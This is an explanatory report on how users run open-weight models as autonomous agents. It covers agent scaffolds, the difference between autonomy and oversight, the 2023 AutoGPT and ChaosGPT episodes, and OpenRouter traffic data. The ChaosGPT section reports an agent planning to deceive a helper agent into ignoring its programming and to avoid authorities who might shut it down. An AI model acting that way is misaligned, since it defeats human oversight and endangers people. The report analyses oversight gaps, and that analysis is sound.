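# How users actually run open-weight models as autonomous agents: the evidence

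## What does it mean to run an open-weight model as an autonomous agent?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. An autonomous agent is a language model inside a program that gives it a goal and tools and lets it take many steps without a person approving each one. Such a program can use any language model, open or closed. AutoGPT made these agents famous in March 2023. *ASTELD*, a classification of agent platforms (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), reports that by early 2026 people with no technical background could install an agent such as OpenClaw and send it instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram. It is much less clear how many of these agents run on open-weight models, what they can access, and whether anyone monitors them.

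### Open and closed weights

A language model's weights are numbers set during training. To produce text, a program splits the input into tokens (short words or parts of words), runs them through the weights and computes a probability for every possible next token. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore counts a model as open-weight only if the developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer that splits the input, a full description of the architecture and enough code to compute those probabilities for any input. With a closed model, all of this stays on the servers of the developer or a licensed host, and the user sends text and gets text back.

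Most downloadable models are not open source, although many people call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. The difference between open-weight and open-source models hardly matters for running an agent, because the weights and the code to run them are enough.

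A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can remove its safety training or put it into an agent with tools without the developer knowing. The developer also cannot take the release back. A site such as Hugging Face, where most people get their models, can remove a file. The *International AI Safety Report* regards such removal as a real barrier to casual misuse, but it does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

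Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, however, that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve, so the people who can misuse them are mostly well-resourced. (Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, releases open-weight models itself and has some interest in making this point, but the hardware requirement is real.) A user without such hardware can pay a company to run the model, but that company can then monitor its customers and cut them off, much as the developer of a closed model can.

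### The agent loop

A model on its own only outputs text. The program around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into action. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers using the company's closed Claude models, describes this process as a loop. The scaffold sends the model the goal, its standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The scaffold carries out any tool calls, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* describes the same loop for Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold that works with many models.

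The model never accesses a disk or a mail server itself. It outputs a structured request, which the scaffold intercepts and executes, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains. Because every action has to pass through the scaffold, that is the natural place to stop and ask a person, and whoever controls the scaffold's settings decides whether this happens.

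Take an invented but ordinary case, an agent that has to tidy a mailbox.

1. The user writes the goal: archive the newsletters, delete the junk, answer anything simple. The scaffold adds descriptions of its mail tools (list, read, move, delete, send). Before anything happens it could have the model draft a plan and ask the user to accept it.
2. The scaffold makes the first model call. Back comes a tool call: list the 200 newest messages. An approval prompt is possible here too, but few users would want one for an action that changes nothing.
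3. The scaffold fetches the list, appends it and calls the model again. The next tool call moves 90 newsletters to the archive. A prompt at this point guards against a nuisance, since the user can move them back.
4. The model requests the deletion of 60 messages as junk. If one of them is an invoice, this is where a prompt earns its keep. When the user says no, the scaffold returns the refusal as the result of the tool call, and the model typically tries another route or reports that it could not proceed.
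5. The model requests a reply to the landlord, agreeing to an inspection on Thursday. Nobody can recall a sent message, so this is the last useful moment to ask. The model might also output a question to the user ("Is Thursday all right?"), but whether it does so depends on the model, whereas the scaffold can enforce a prompt every time.
6. The model returns a summary with no tool call, and the loop ends. The user can now read the log and the sent folder, or not.

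A user who is watching can also interrupt the run at any moment.

Little in the loop forces it to stop. Anthropic's kit lets developers cap the number of turns and the money spent. It sets neither limit by default, though the guide recommends a budget for agents in production. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documents a default limit of 48 hours for each attempt by a model, excluding time spent waiting for an approval. If the attempt fails and the scaffold switches to a fallback model, the limit restarts, so a whole run can last longer than 48 hours. Users can also remove the limit by setting it to zero. In Hermes Agent, a main agent and its helpers share a budget of iterations.

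A scheduled agent can run with nobody present. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, the index to that agent's documentation, lists an email connection, scheduled jobs and standing goals that the agent pursues across turns until it has met them. The mailbox agent could start at six every morning, with nobody there to answer an approval prompt. By default in Anthropic's kit, a tool call that no rule allows in advance fails if the developer has provided no way to ask for approval. Anyone who wants an agent to work unattended therefore has an innocent reason to turn on auto-approval, at least for some tools.

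### The scaffold, the model and the host

An open-source agent running on a laptop very often uses a model that is closed, runs on another computer, or both. OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a program on its author's Mac that sent its requests to Claude, a closed model, and Li and colleagues date its support for other models to the end of January 2026. Nous Research's sample code for using Hermes Agent inside other programs also names a Claude model, but the company publishes a guide to running a downloaded model on a Mac and connecting Hermes Agent to it. We therefore can't infer from a scaffold's licence which model a user has chosen or whose computer that model runs on.

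| Scaffold | Model | Where the model runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Closed | Servers of the developer or a licensed host | OpenClaw on a laptop, calling Claude |
| Open source | Open-weight | A hosting company's servers | Hermes Agent calling DeepSeek R1 through a paid service |
| Open source | Open-weight | The user's own or rented machine | Hermes Agent calling a small model on the same Mac |
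| Closed source | Closed | Servers of the developer or a licensed host | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, calling Claude |
| Closed source | Open-weight | Either kind of server | A firm's private agent calling gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI |

This section omits closed models running on the user's own machine because that would require leaked or stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no known, confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

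The number of OpenClaw installations doesn't show how many agents use open-weight models, because an unknown share of installations call Claude or another closed model. The available evidence also depends on where the model runs. A hosting company can read the records of an open-weight model on its servers and close the user's account, but it has no such records or account when the user runs the same model on their own Mac.

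### How much autonomy, and how much oversight

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts existing scales of agent autonomy by what they measure: how well the agent performs tasks, what role it plays, or what role is left to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present the most developed scale of the last type in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. As autonomy increases, the user goes from being an operator who directs everything to a collaborator, a consultant, an approver whom the agent needs only when it gets stuck, and finally an observer. Feng and colleagues insist that autonomy is a design choice and separate from ability, so a very capable agent that must check with its user before every action has low autonomy, while an agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised has high autonomy.

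The calculator example also shows why this scale is hard to use for judging real deployments. It measures how far the user has stepped back, but not what the agent can access. Separate scales for autonomy and oversight are more useful. Autonomy then means how many steps the agent takes on its own and with what access, such as reading mail, deleting it, running commands on the machine or spending money. Oversight means who checks the agent's actions, and when. The user or someone at the host can approve actions beforehand, monitor them as they happen or review them afterwards, and software can do part of the checking.

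The two scales are independent. The mailbox agent, with permission to delete and send, may take 300 steps while its owner approves each deletion, or take the same 300 steps overnight with every approval prompt turned off. *Defining AI Agents* states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, and Li and colleagues rate OpenClaw as high as level four on a five-level scale, where level five means operating with no human oversight. Both judgements are about what the software is designed for, but a user who starts a level-four agent and goes to bed still leaves it without oversight that night.

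An approval prompt is also weaker evidence of oversight than it looks, because it shows only that someone had the chance to object. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study, commissioned by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do seem to read some things. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were probably more careless than they would have been with their own files at risk, but the conclusion holds even if the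 figures are discounted generously.

A high-autonomy, low-oversight deployment is one in which an agent acts over many steps with real access, and nobody approves its actions or reviews them promptly. How soon a review must happen depends on the action. A weekly check of the mailbox may be soon enough to recover a deleted invoice from the trash, but it is too late to stop the letter to the landlord from being sent.

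### The claim and the evidence for it

The claim under test is that, for any capable open-weight model, some user is almost certain to run it with high autonomy and little oversight. One such user per model is enough to make the claim true, so it could hold even if the practice were very rare, and evidence that most people are careful would not refute it. "Capable" has to mean able to carry a task through many rounds of tool calls. Otherwise the claim is trivial, because anyone can leave a model running that loses track of its task after three calls. Hosted inference counts as well as self-hosting, since the claim is about the model, regardless of where it runs. Because the claim covers any capable model, a documented case with one model proves it only for that model. Extending it to another takes an argument about how many people try such things and how likely each of them is to do so with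 that model.

Five kinds of evidence bear on this.

- Traffic records, the logs of companies that run models or route requests to them, show which models agents call and how heavily, but they miss every self-hosted model and seldom reveal whether a person was watching.
- Internet scans find model servers and agents that answer from a public address. They miss whatever sits behind a home router or a firewall, and a server that answers may have no agent attached.
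- Download counts show interest in a model and set no limit on its use, since one person may download it ten times, or once and pass on copies, or never run it at all.
- User posts can show that a particular person ran a particular model with particular settings, if the account is true; the people who post are not a sample of anything.
- Incidents show what agents did with real access. They come to light only when something goes wrong and someone reports it, and the reports often leave out the model.

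The evidence is thinnest for self-hosted open-weight models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from the company's own coding agent and public interface to study how much freedom people give their agents. Nobody holds such a record for models that people run at home. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports over 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, but this figure doesn't show how many of those downloads ended up inside an agent. The paper also warns that the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track. Researchers can also score how much autonomy a scaffold permits by reading its code without running it, as *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* does, but they can't see the settings a user picks after installing it, because those are on the user's machine.

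## What did AutoGPT and ChaosGPT show in 2023?

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Anyone with a paid OpenAI account could install AutoGPT and give it a goal, which one of OpenAI's GPT models would then work towards. Six days later an anonymous user posted a video in which a copy of AutoGPT, renamed ChaosGPT and running without approval prompts, pursued the goal of destroying humanity. People still cite the episode in arguments about open models, although ChaosGPT used a closed model.

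### How AutoGPT worked

AutoGPT asked the user for a name, a role and up to five goals for the agent, and built a prompt from the answers. The model replied in a fixed format with thoughts, reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a single command. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces one step from VueGPT, an agent for building websites with the VueJS framework. The agent planned to check for a newer version of VueJS and gave a Google search as its command. AutoGPT carried out commands like this and prompted the model again with the results. People at the time called this self-prompting, and today's agents run on much the same loop.

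In 2023, AutoGPT could search and browse the web, read and write files, run code, generate images, and start other GPT agents to do part of the work. By default it stopped after every step. According to Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's instruction page, the user could then type "y" to authorise the command, "n" to quit, or feedback for the model. Typing "y -50" authorised the next 50 commands before the user had seen them.

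Continuous mode removed the prompt, and users turned the mode on by adding one word to the command that started the program. The instruction page advised against using it, calling it potentially dangerous and warning that the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The same page gave a ready-made command for starting AutoGPT in this mode. AutoGPT's later documentation lists an option for limiting a continuous run.

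AutoGPT's scaffold was open source, but its language model was not. Users needed either a key to OpenAI's API, the paid interface for sending requests to the company's models, or access to the same models through Microsoft's cloud. The only open-weight option was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that users could choose instead of OpenAI's.

BabyAGI appeared within weeks of AutoGPT and worked in a similar way. It gave GPT-4 a goal, such as a meal plan for the week, asked for a to-do list and then prompted the model through the items. Fortune (2023) described it in mid-April as an assistant that could plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers. (The article treats BabyAGI as one version of AutoGPT, but they were separate projects.)

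### Fame, cost and endless loops

Xiao reports that by 13 April, AutoGPT had gained 44,000 stars in seven days on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, so the count measures attention. It doesn't show how many people installed the program, let alone how many turned on continuous mode.

Users who installed AutoGPT soon found it expensive to run. GPT-4 cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of prompt and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. Xiao assumed that each step filled the model's 8,000-token window, with 6,400 tokens for the prompt and 1,600 for the output, which comes to 28.8 cents a step. A small task often took 50 steps, or $14.40. This is a high estimate, since the first steps of a run would hardly fill the window. AutoGPT also couldn't save a method that had worked, so a user who had paid for a Christmas recipe would pay as much again for a Thanksgiving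 one.

Many runs never finished. Tom's Hardware tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI over a couple of weeks in April 2023 and couldn't find one practical use that either handled well. The agents ran on the same models that made mistakes in ordinary chat, but a chat user can notice a mistake and correct it, while the agents kept going on the wrong path. Xiao blamed the small set of commands and the models' weakness at breaking a problem down into them. Developers also suspected the agent's memory, because a program that has lost track of a finished subtask will start it again. Chatterjee's *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* also reports complaints that agents got stuck in loops for long periods without producing results.

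Xiao also mentions tweets from users whose agents were still looping after running all night. AutoGPT paused after every step unless the user had told it not to, so these agents must have had continuous mode on or a large batch of commands approved in advance, unless their users stayed up to approve each step. If the tweets are accurate, some people were leaving agents unattended for ordinary purposes within two weeks of AutoGPT's release. This evidence is secondhand, though, and Xiao doesn't give the agents' settings.

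Some users also gave AutoGPT serious access, or at least said they had. New Atlas' *The insane promise* quotes Joshua Browder, the chief executive of DoNotPay, who wrote on 29 April that he had connected AutoGPT to his bank, financial statements, credit report and email, and was $217.85 better off so far. His post also promoted his company's upcoming GPT-4 chat product, and New Atlas drily complimented him on the marketing. The post doesn't show how closely he watched the agent. *Known use cases of continuous mode*, from Packt's 2024 handbook on AutoGPT, gives a less excited account. The writer says he prefers to run the program continuously, as a personal assistant that reports back or asks only when it needs input.

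All of this concerns an open scaffold calling a closed model. The clearest early case of an open-weight model in such a scaffold comes from researchers. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude with Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, inside AutoGPT-style agents. It tested the agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. So by June 2023 it was possible to run an AutoGPT-style agent on a downloadable model, at least in simulation. The benchmark doesn't show whether many hobbyists did so at home.

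### ChaosGPT, April 2023

Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, dates the first ChaosGPT video to 5 April 2023. The video begins with the program's settings, which show continuous mode switched on. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user had given the agent the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The user also filled all five places for goals:

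1. Destroy humanity.
2. Establish global dominance.
3. Cause chaos and destruction.
4. Control humanity through manipulation.
5. Attain immortality.

Each goal, as reproduced by IFLScience, came with a motive. In the third, the AI takes pleasure in destruction for its own amusement. The malice in the agent's later output was therefore already in the prompt, so that output is not evidence that the model became malicious by itself.

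The video lasts about 25 minutes. According to Futurism, the tools that appear in it are web browsing, reading and writing files, communicating with other GPT agents, and running code. The model's first reply contained a plan to find the most destructive weapons available to humans, and its first command was a Google search for them. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

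The program then started a helper agent on GPT-3.5 to do more research on weapons. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then output a plan to deceive the helper and instruct it to ignore its programming. This didn't work either, and the program went back to searching Google by itself.

ChaosGPT's only effect on the outside world was on Twitter. On 5 April its account posted two tweets, one musing about getting hold of a Tsar Bomba and the other calling for the elimination of human beings. From 9 April it tried to recruit internet personalities. About a week after the first video, Vice covered a second one in *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity Through Manipulation'*. In the second video, the model's output ranked the goals by what the agent could achieve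 with its current resources and put manipulation first. The new plan was to read the comments on its tweets, reply to them and research manipulation techniques.

Harrison Dupré, in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, quotes the self-criticism attached to this plan. It included keeping the methods legal and avoiding the notice of authorities who might shut the agent down, though a public account named ChaosGPT made it hard to avoid notice. One of the account's replies told a user that humanity was doomed.

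Reports of the account's following range from 19 people to about 10,000, mainly because reporters looked at different times.

| When | Followers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 April 2023 | 19 | Vice |
| About 12 April | About 2,600 | Vice |
| Undated, after the change of plan | Over 7,000 | IFLScience |
| Undated, after Vice's second report | About 10,000 | Harrison Dupré |

Most of these followers were probably there to watch. At the time of Vice's second report, the tweets had fewer than a hundred likes each, and many of the comments were mocking.

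After that the project seems to have gone quiet. The latest tweet that Harrison Dupré quotes includes "I am here to stay", but none of these reports mentions a third video or explains how the experiment ended. Continuous mode only skips the approval prompts, although Vice and Futurism both wrote that it would keep the program going until it had achieved its goals. A run ends if the user presses Ctrl+C, the computer is turned off, or OpenAI stops accepting the key.

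In *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user doubted for this reason that the agent was still running. The same user was working on a version of BabyAGI that could "run forever", for good purposes, and had found the usual database too expensive. The cost also makes a nonstop run unlikely, at least on GPT-4. According to Xiao, one GPT-4 call takes about ten seconds. At that rate, an agent making full-sized calls nonstop would make 8,640 a day, which at 28.8 cents each would cost nearly $2,500.

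### Which model it used, and who could have stopped it

ChaosGPT more likely ran on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, and both models are closed. The most specific account is in The Decoder, which describes ChaosGPT as a modified AutoGPT running GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API. The reports that point to GPT-4 seem to rely on AutoGPT's description of itself. Futurism quotes the project's slogan about making GPT-4 fully autonomous, and IFLScience quotes a similar line, but neither quote describes this particular run. AutoGPT also had a GPT-3.5-only setting for people without access to GPT-4. The helper agent doesn't settle the question, since AutoGPT used GPT-3.5 for some jobs even when GPT-4 was doing the main work.

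If the main agent did run on GPT-3.5, the same model produced plans for world domination under one prompt and declined to help under another. In that case, giving the model a villainous role was enough to override whatever training led to the peaceful reply, at least for a few searches and tweets.

ChaosGPT's scaffold was open, but it ran on the same family of closed models as ChatGPT, so the episode is not evidence of what people do with open weights. The press is partly responsible for the idea that ChaosGPT was an open model. Vice presented the video as a look at the state of open-source AI, and Futurism contrasted ChaosGPT with "closed-source programs like ChatGPT".

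OpenAI could have stopped ChaosGPT, because every step the agent took required a request to the company's servers under a paying account's key. OpenAI could easily have noticed the agent, since Futurism found that the only account it followed on Twitter was OpenAI's. The reports by Vice, The Decoder, Futurism and Know Your Meme don't mention OpenAI revoking the key, but they mostly cover the first week or two, so they would have missed a later ban. Twitter could also have suspended the agent's account. If the operator had used a downloaded model on their own machine, Twitter could still have done this, but the model's developer would have had no way to intervene.

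### Was it a performance?

ChaosGPT was almost certainly a stunt, at least in part. Its creator wrote a cartoon villain into the prompt, opened a Twitter account for it and published the results on YouTube as "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". Harrison Dupré presumed that the creator, not the program, had uploaded the second video.

It isn't clear whether the agent or its author sent the tweets. None of the tools Futurism lists is made for posting to Twitter. The author may have added one, since the video's description calls the program a modified version of AutoGPT. The agent may also have posted by running code, or the author may have copied the text to Twitter by hand. Without logs of the run, there is no way to tell which happened.

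If ChaosGPT was a performance, that matters most for judging how much oversight it had. Someone recording an agent for an audience is presumably watching it and can stop it when it does something alarming. Although ChaosGPT ran with auto-approval, it may have been supervised more closely than the agents other people left looping overnight. It is therefore a doubtful example of a high-autonomy, low-oversight deployment. An agent stuck all night on someone's market research would be a better one.

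Unless the video's author faked the recording, one person gave an agent a destructive goal within six days of AutoGPT's release and turned off the approval prompts despite the warning. Citing ChaosGPT as a sign of what people will do is justified to that extent. Futurism worried more about the human motives behind the experiment than about anything the program achieved. Showing off is a fairly dependable motive. The first video drew over 119,000 views in a week, though it mostly showed a series of Google searches, and the next capable model will offer someone the same opportunity. A person who means it as a joke can also do damage if the agent is competent and has real access.

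ChaosGPT was neither. Its failure reflects the limits of a GPT model in a crude loop in April 2023, so it doesn't help predict what a current agent would do with the same prompt. The episode also doesn't help estimate how common such users are, because it is a single notorious case, the 44,000 GitHub stars aren't a count of users, and anyone who tried the same thing privately left no video.

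## Which models do users of open-source agents choose?

ChaosGPT's author had little choice of language model, because AutoGPT worked only with OpenAI's. Users of today's open-source agents can choose from hundreds. The best record of their choices comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from a single account to models at more than 60 providers. In late 2026, open-weight models handled most of the traffic that the agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent sent through OpenRouter. A year earlier, closed models still handled most of the work that involved tools. Price explains much of the change. The figures leave out everyone who connects to a model some other way.

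### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and Hermes Agent in February 2026. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* describes OpenClaw as a personal assistant that manages files, browses the web and executes shell commands. It keeps its memory between conversations, and it can run around the clock and prepare a briefing every morning. Hermes Agent does much the same with more than 40 built-in tools. It also saves successful methods as reusable skills, which AutoGPT couldn't do.

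*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what people ask OpenClaw to do, using logs of 110,170 sessions, of which 76,155 (69%) involved tools. Typical requests were to inspect a code repository, edit files, run commands or extract data, so developers are probably overrepresented. The researchers turned some of the sessions into 281 test tasks, and the best of 14 models solved 65.8% of them. That is far from reliable, but in 2023 Tom's Hardware couldn't find any practical use that AutoGPT handled well.

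Users can choose a model by changing one setting. An OpenClaw user runs a setup command, selects OpenRouter as the provider, enters a key and names a model in the configuration file. The user can also enter "auto" to have OpenRouter pick a model for each request, so the rankings include some models that OpenRouter picked. In Hermes Agent, according to Nous Research's documentation, the user can name a model at the start, switch with a "/model" command, list fallbacks or set a different model for a particular chat channel.

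It is harder to say how many people use these agents. Lv and colleagues call OpenClaw one of the fastest-growing projects on GitHub, but they are counting stars, which measure attention rather than use, as they did for AutoGPT. Traffic is a better guide. RoboRhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw’s OpenRouter Top Spot* reports that Hermes Agent overtook OpenClaw on 10 May 2026, with 224 billion tokens that day against 186 billion. On 24 November, OpenRouter's ranking of apps showed 1.75 trillion tokens for Hermes Agent and 488 billion for OpenClaw. These also look like daily figures, since the ranking's longer-term total for Hermes Agent is about thirty times as large. If so, Hermes Agent's traffic grew almost eightfold in six and a half months, while OpenClaw's more than doubled.

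### Mostly roleplay until late 2025

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. Three of its five authors work for OpenRouter and the other two for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They saw only metadata from billions of requests, with no prompts or replies. Each record gave the model, the provider, the time, the number of tokens in and out, and whether the request ended in a tool call. They could not see from these records what any agent did.

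The data on what people used the models for come from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts and replies, sampled from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. An agent's prompt usually opens with the scaffold's standing instructions, so the classifier may have labelled some agent runs by those instructions rather than by the actual task.

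Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Chinese models grew the most, from 1.2% of tokens in their weakest week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Usage jumped when developers released strong open models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and stayed up afterwards, which suggests that people were putting the models to real use and not just trying them out.

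Roleplay, which includes interactive fiction and adult chat, made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming 15–20%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models suit roleplay partly because content filters restrict them less. Programming is closer to what agents do, and closed models handled most of it. Across all models, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. For most of that time, users spent more than 60% of their programming money on Claude models.

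Closed models also dominated tool use. In early 2025, GPT-4o mini and two generations of Claude accounted for most of the tokens in requests with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained quickly from the end of September. Among the newer models the paper highlights, only GLM 4.5 from Z.AI had open weights. The chart behind this ranking counts requests that offered the model a tool, whether or not the model used it. So when OpenClaw came out, more of the tokens sent to open-weight models on OpenRouter were for stories than for agents.

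### The most-used models in late 2026

OpenRouter now publishes a usage page for each large agent. The OpenClaw page showed 10.5 trillion tokens on 4 December 2026, and the Hermes Agent page showed 56.8 trillion on 18 November. Each page also ranks the ten models the agent used most that month. The table combines the two rankings, with tokens in trillions. A dash means the model was outside that agent's top ten.

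| Model | Developer | Weights | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | Published | 3.03 | 3.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | Published, MIT licence | 1.54 | 12.7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | Published | 1.41 | 3.27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Published, MIT licence | 0.965 | 9.17 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.AI | Probably published | 0.523 | 3.46 |
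| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | Probably published | 0.347 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | Probably published | 0.216 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 | DeepSeek | Published, MIT licence | 0.187 | – |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.AI | Probably published | 0.164 | – |
| Solar Mini 4 | Upstage | Unclear | – | 3.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Closed | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | – | 1.32 |

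DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash and the updated version, 1017, under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. The first V4 Flash, from April 2026, has the same licence, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. This is presumably the version that OpenRouter labels 0423. StepFun put the weights of Step 5 Preview on Hugging Face on 15 October, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *阶跃 Step 5 Preview 大模型权重开放，支持 100 万 token 上下文窗口*. MiniMax released the weights of M3.1 Flash on 23 October, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash 开源模型权重，总参数 428B*.

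The evidence for the "probably published" models is weaker. Best AI Roundup's *StepFun*, an entry in a model directory, describes Nemotron 3 Ultra as open. The company behind the GLM models published the weights of an earlier version, GLM-5.1. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that it had retired V4 Flash from its own service, so if other hosts were still running the 0731 version of V4 Flash two months later, they must have had the weights.

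Among the top ten models in OpenClaw, those with published weights account for 84% of tokens. Including the models that probably have open weights raises this to 98.5%, and GPT-6 Luna, the only closed model, accounts for the other 1.5%. In Hermes Agent's top ten, models with published weights account for 67% of tokens. The share rises to 83% with the models that are probably open, and to 93% if Solar Mini 4 is open too. The two closed models account for the other 7%.

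These percentages leave out the models below tenth place, which handled about a fifth of OpenClaw's tokens and a quarter of Hermes Agent's. These fractions assume that the totals also cover about a month. They can't be all-time totals, because Hermes Agent's fell to 52.9 trillion within six days. Even if all the lower-ranked models were closed, the published and probably published models in the top ten would still have 80% of OpenClaw's tokens and 62% of Hermes Agent's.

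Token counts have grown even more than the shares. Hermes Agent alone sent nearly 22 trillion tokens in a month to the two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Aubakirova and colleagues counted 14.4 trillion tokens for all of DeepSeek's open models, across all OpenRouter users, from November 2024 to November 2025.

OpenRouter has recorded OpenClaw using 504 different models and Hermes Agent using 572. These counts include closed models and several versions of the same model, and people may have tried many of them only briefly. The counts are still relevant to the claim that *any* capable open model will have a user who gives it high autonomy, because they show people connecting agents to far more models than the popular few. They don't show what permissions those agents had.

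### Price

Running an agent has become very cheap. DeepSeek's off-peak prices are $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output, and its peak prices are double (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). MiniMax charges the same $0.15 and $0.60 for M3.1 Flash, about half the price of the model's predecessor (ABC Color, 2026, *La china MiniMax lanza una IA más rápida y barata*).

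In 2023, Xiao put the cost of a 50-step AutoGPT task on GPT-4 at $14.40. The same number of tokens would cost $3.60 on Claude Opus 4.7, at The Decoder's listed prices for April 2026, and about 10 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices. The difference matters even more for an agent that runs continuously. One full-sized AutoGPT call every ten seconds would have cost nearly $2,500 a day on GPT-4, but would now cost between $17 and $33 on DeepSeek, depending on the hours, which an ordinary person can afford.

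Caching usually makes the real bill lower still. The scaffold sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, and a host can store the results of processing that text and charge less when it is sent again. DeepSeek's off-peak price for cached input is $0.003 per million tokens, a fiftieth of its price for new input. Franzen points out that an agent working on the same code may reread far more text than it reads for the first time, and DeepSeek notes that charges for cached input are often a large share of an agent's cost.

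Some models may rank highly partly because their developers offered them free that month. StepFun's *Pricing Details* advertised Step 3.5 Flash as free on OpenRouter and encouraged users to upgrade their agents with it. In March 2026 the model led OpenClaw's ranking, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】階躍星辰Step 3.5 Flash全面開源，衝上OpenClaw榜首* (2026). MiniMax M2.5 came second, a free version of Trinity Large Preview third, Kimi K2.5 fourth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fifth. NVIDIA's *Stepfun ai* lists Step 5 Preview, the most popular model on OpenClaw in December, as free on NVIDIA's service, with 22 million calls in 30 days.

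Price seems to matter more to these users than downloadable weights. They were using two cheap hosted models days or weeks before the weights were released. Step 5 Preview was already second in OpenRouter's daily and weekly rankings when StepFun released its weights. MiniMax M3.1 Flash went online on 19 October and, by the company's own count, processed over 100 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, before anyone could download it.

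The open-weight share could therefore fall again without any change in what users want. StepFun has since replaced Step 5 Preview with Step 5, whose weights are closed but which it promises to publish later, according to the Russian news report *StepFun выпустила ИИ-модель Step 5 с 600 млрд параметров* (2026). Step 5 Preview accounts for more than a third of the tokens in OpenClaw's top ten. If its users switch to Step 5 before the weights are published, all of those tokens will count as closed-weight use.

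### What the rankings leave out

OpenRouter's rankings include only apps that opt into usage tracking. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent do, but a scaffold written for private use won't appear. The rankings also omit anyone who runs either agent without OpenRouter, such as an OpenClaw user who buys Claude access directly from Anthropic. CodeSOTA, in *Hermes Agent*, incorrectly claims that Hermes Agent sends every call through OpenRouter; Nous Research's documentation describes built-in connections to other services.

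The OpenRouter figures also omit direct connections to open-weight models. DeepSeek supports OpenClaw through its own service, and MiniMax reported 100 trillion tokens over three days, about 70 times what OpenClaw sent to the same model through OpenRouter in a month. It isn't certain, but the omission probably hides more use of closed models than of open ones, because a router is most useful to people who compare prices and switch often, and someone who has settled on Claude has little reason to pay for one.

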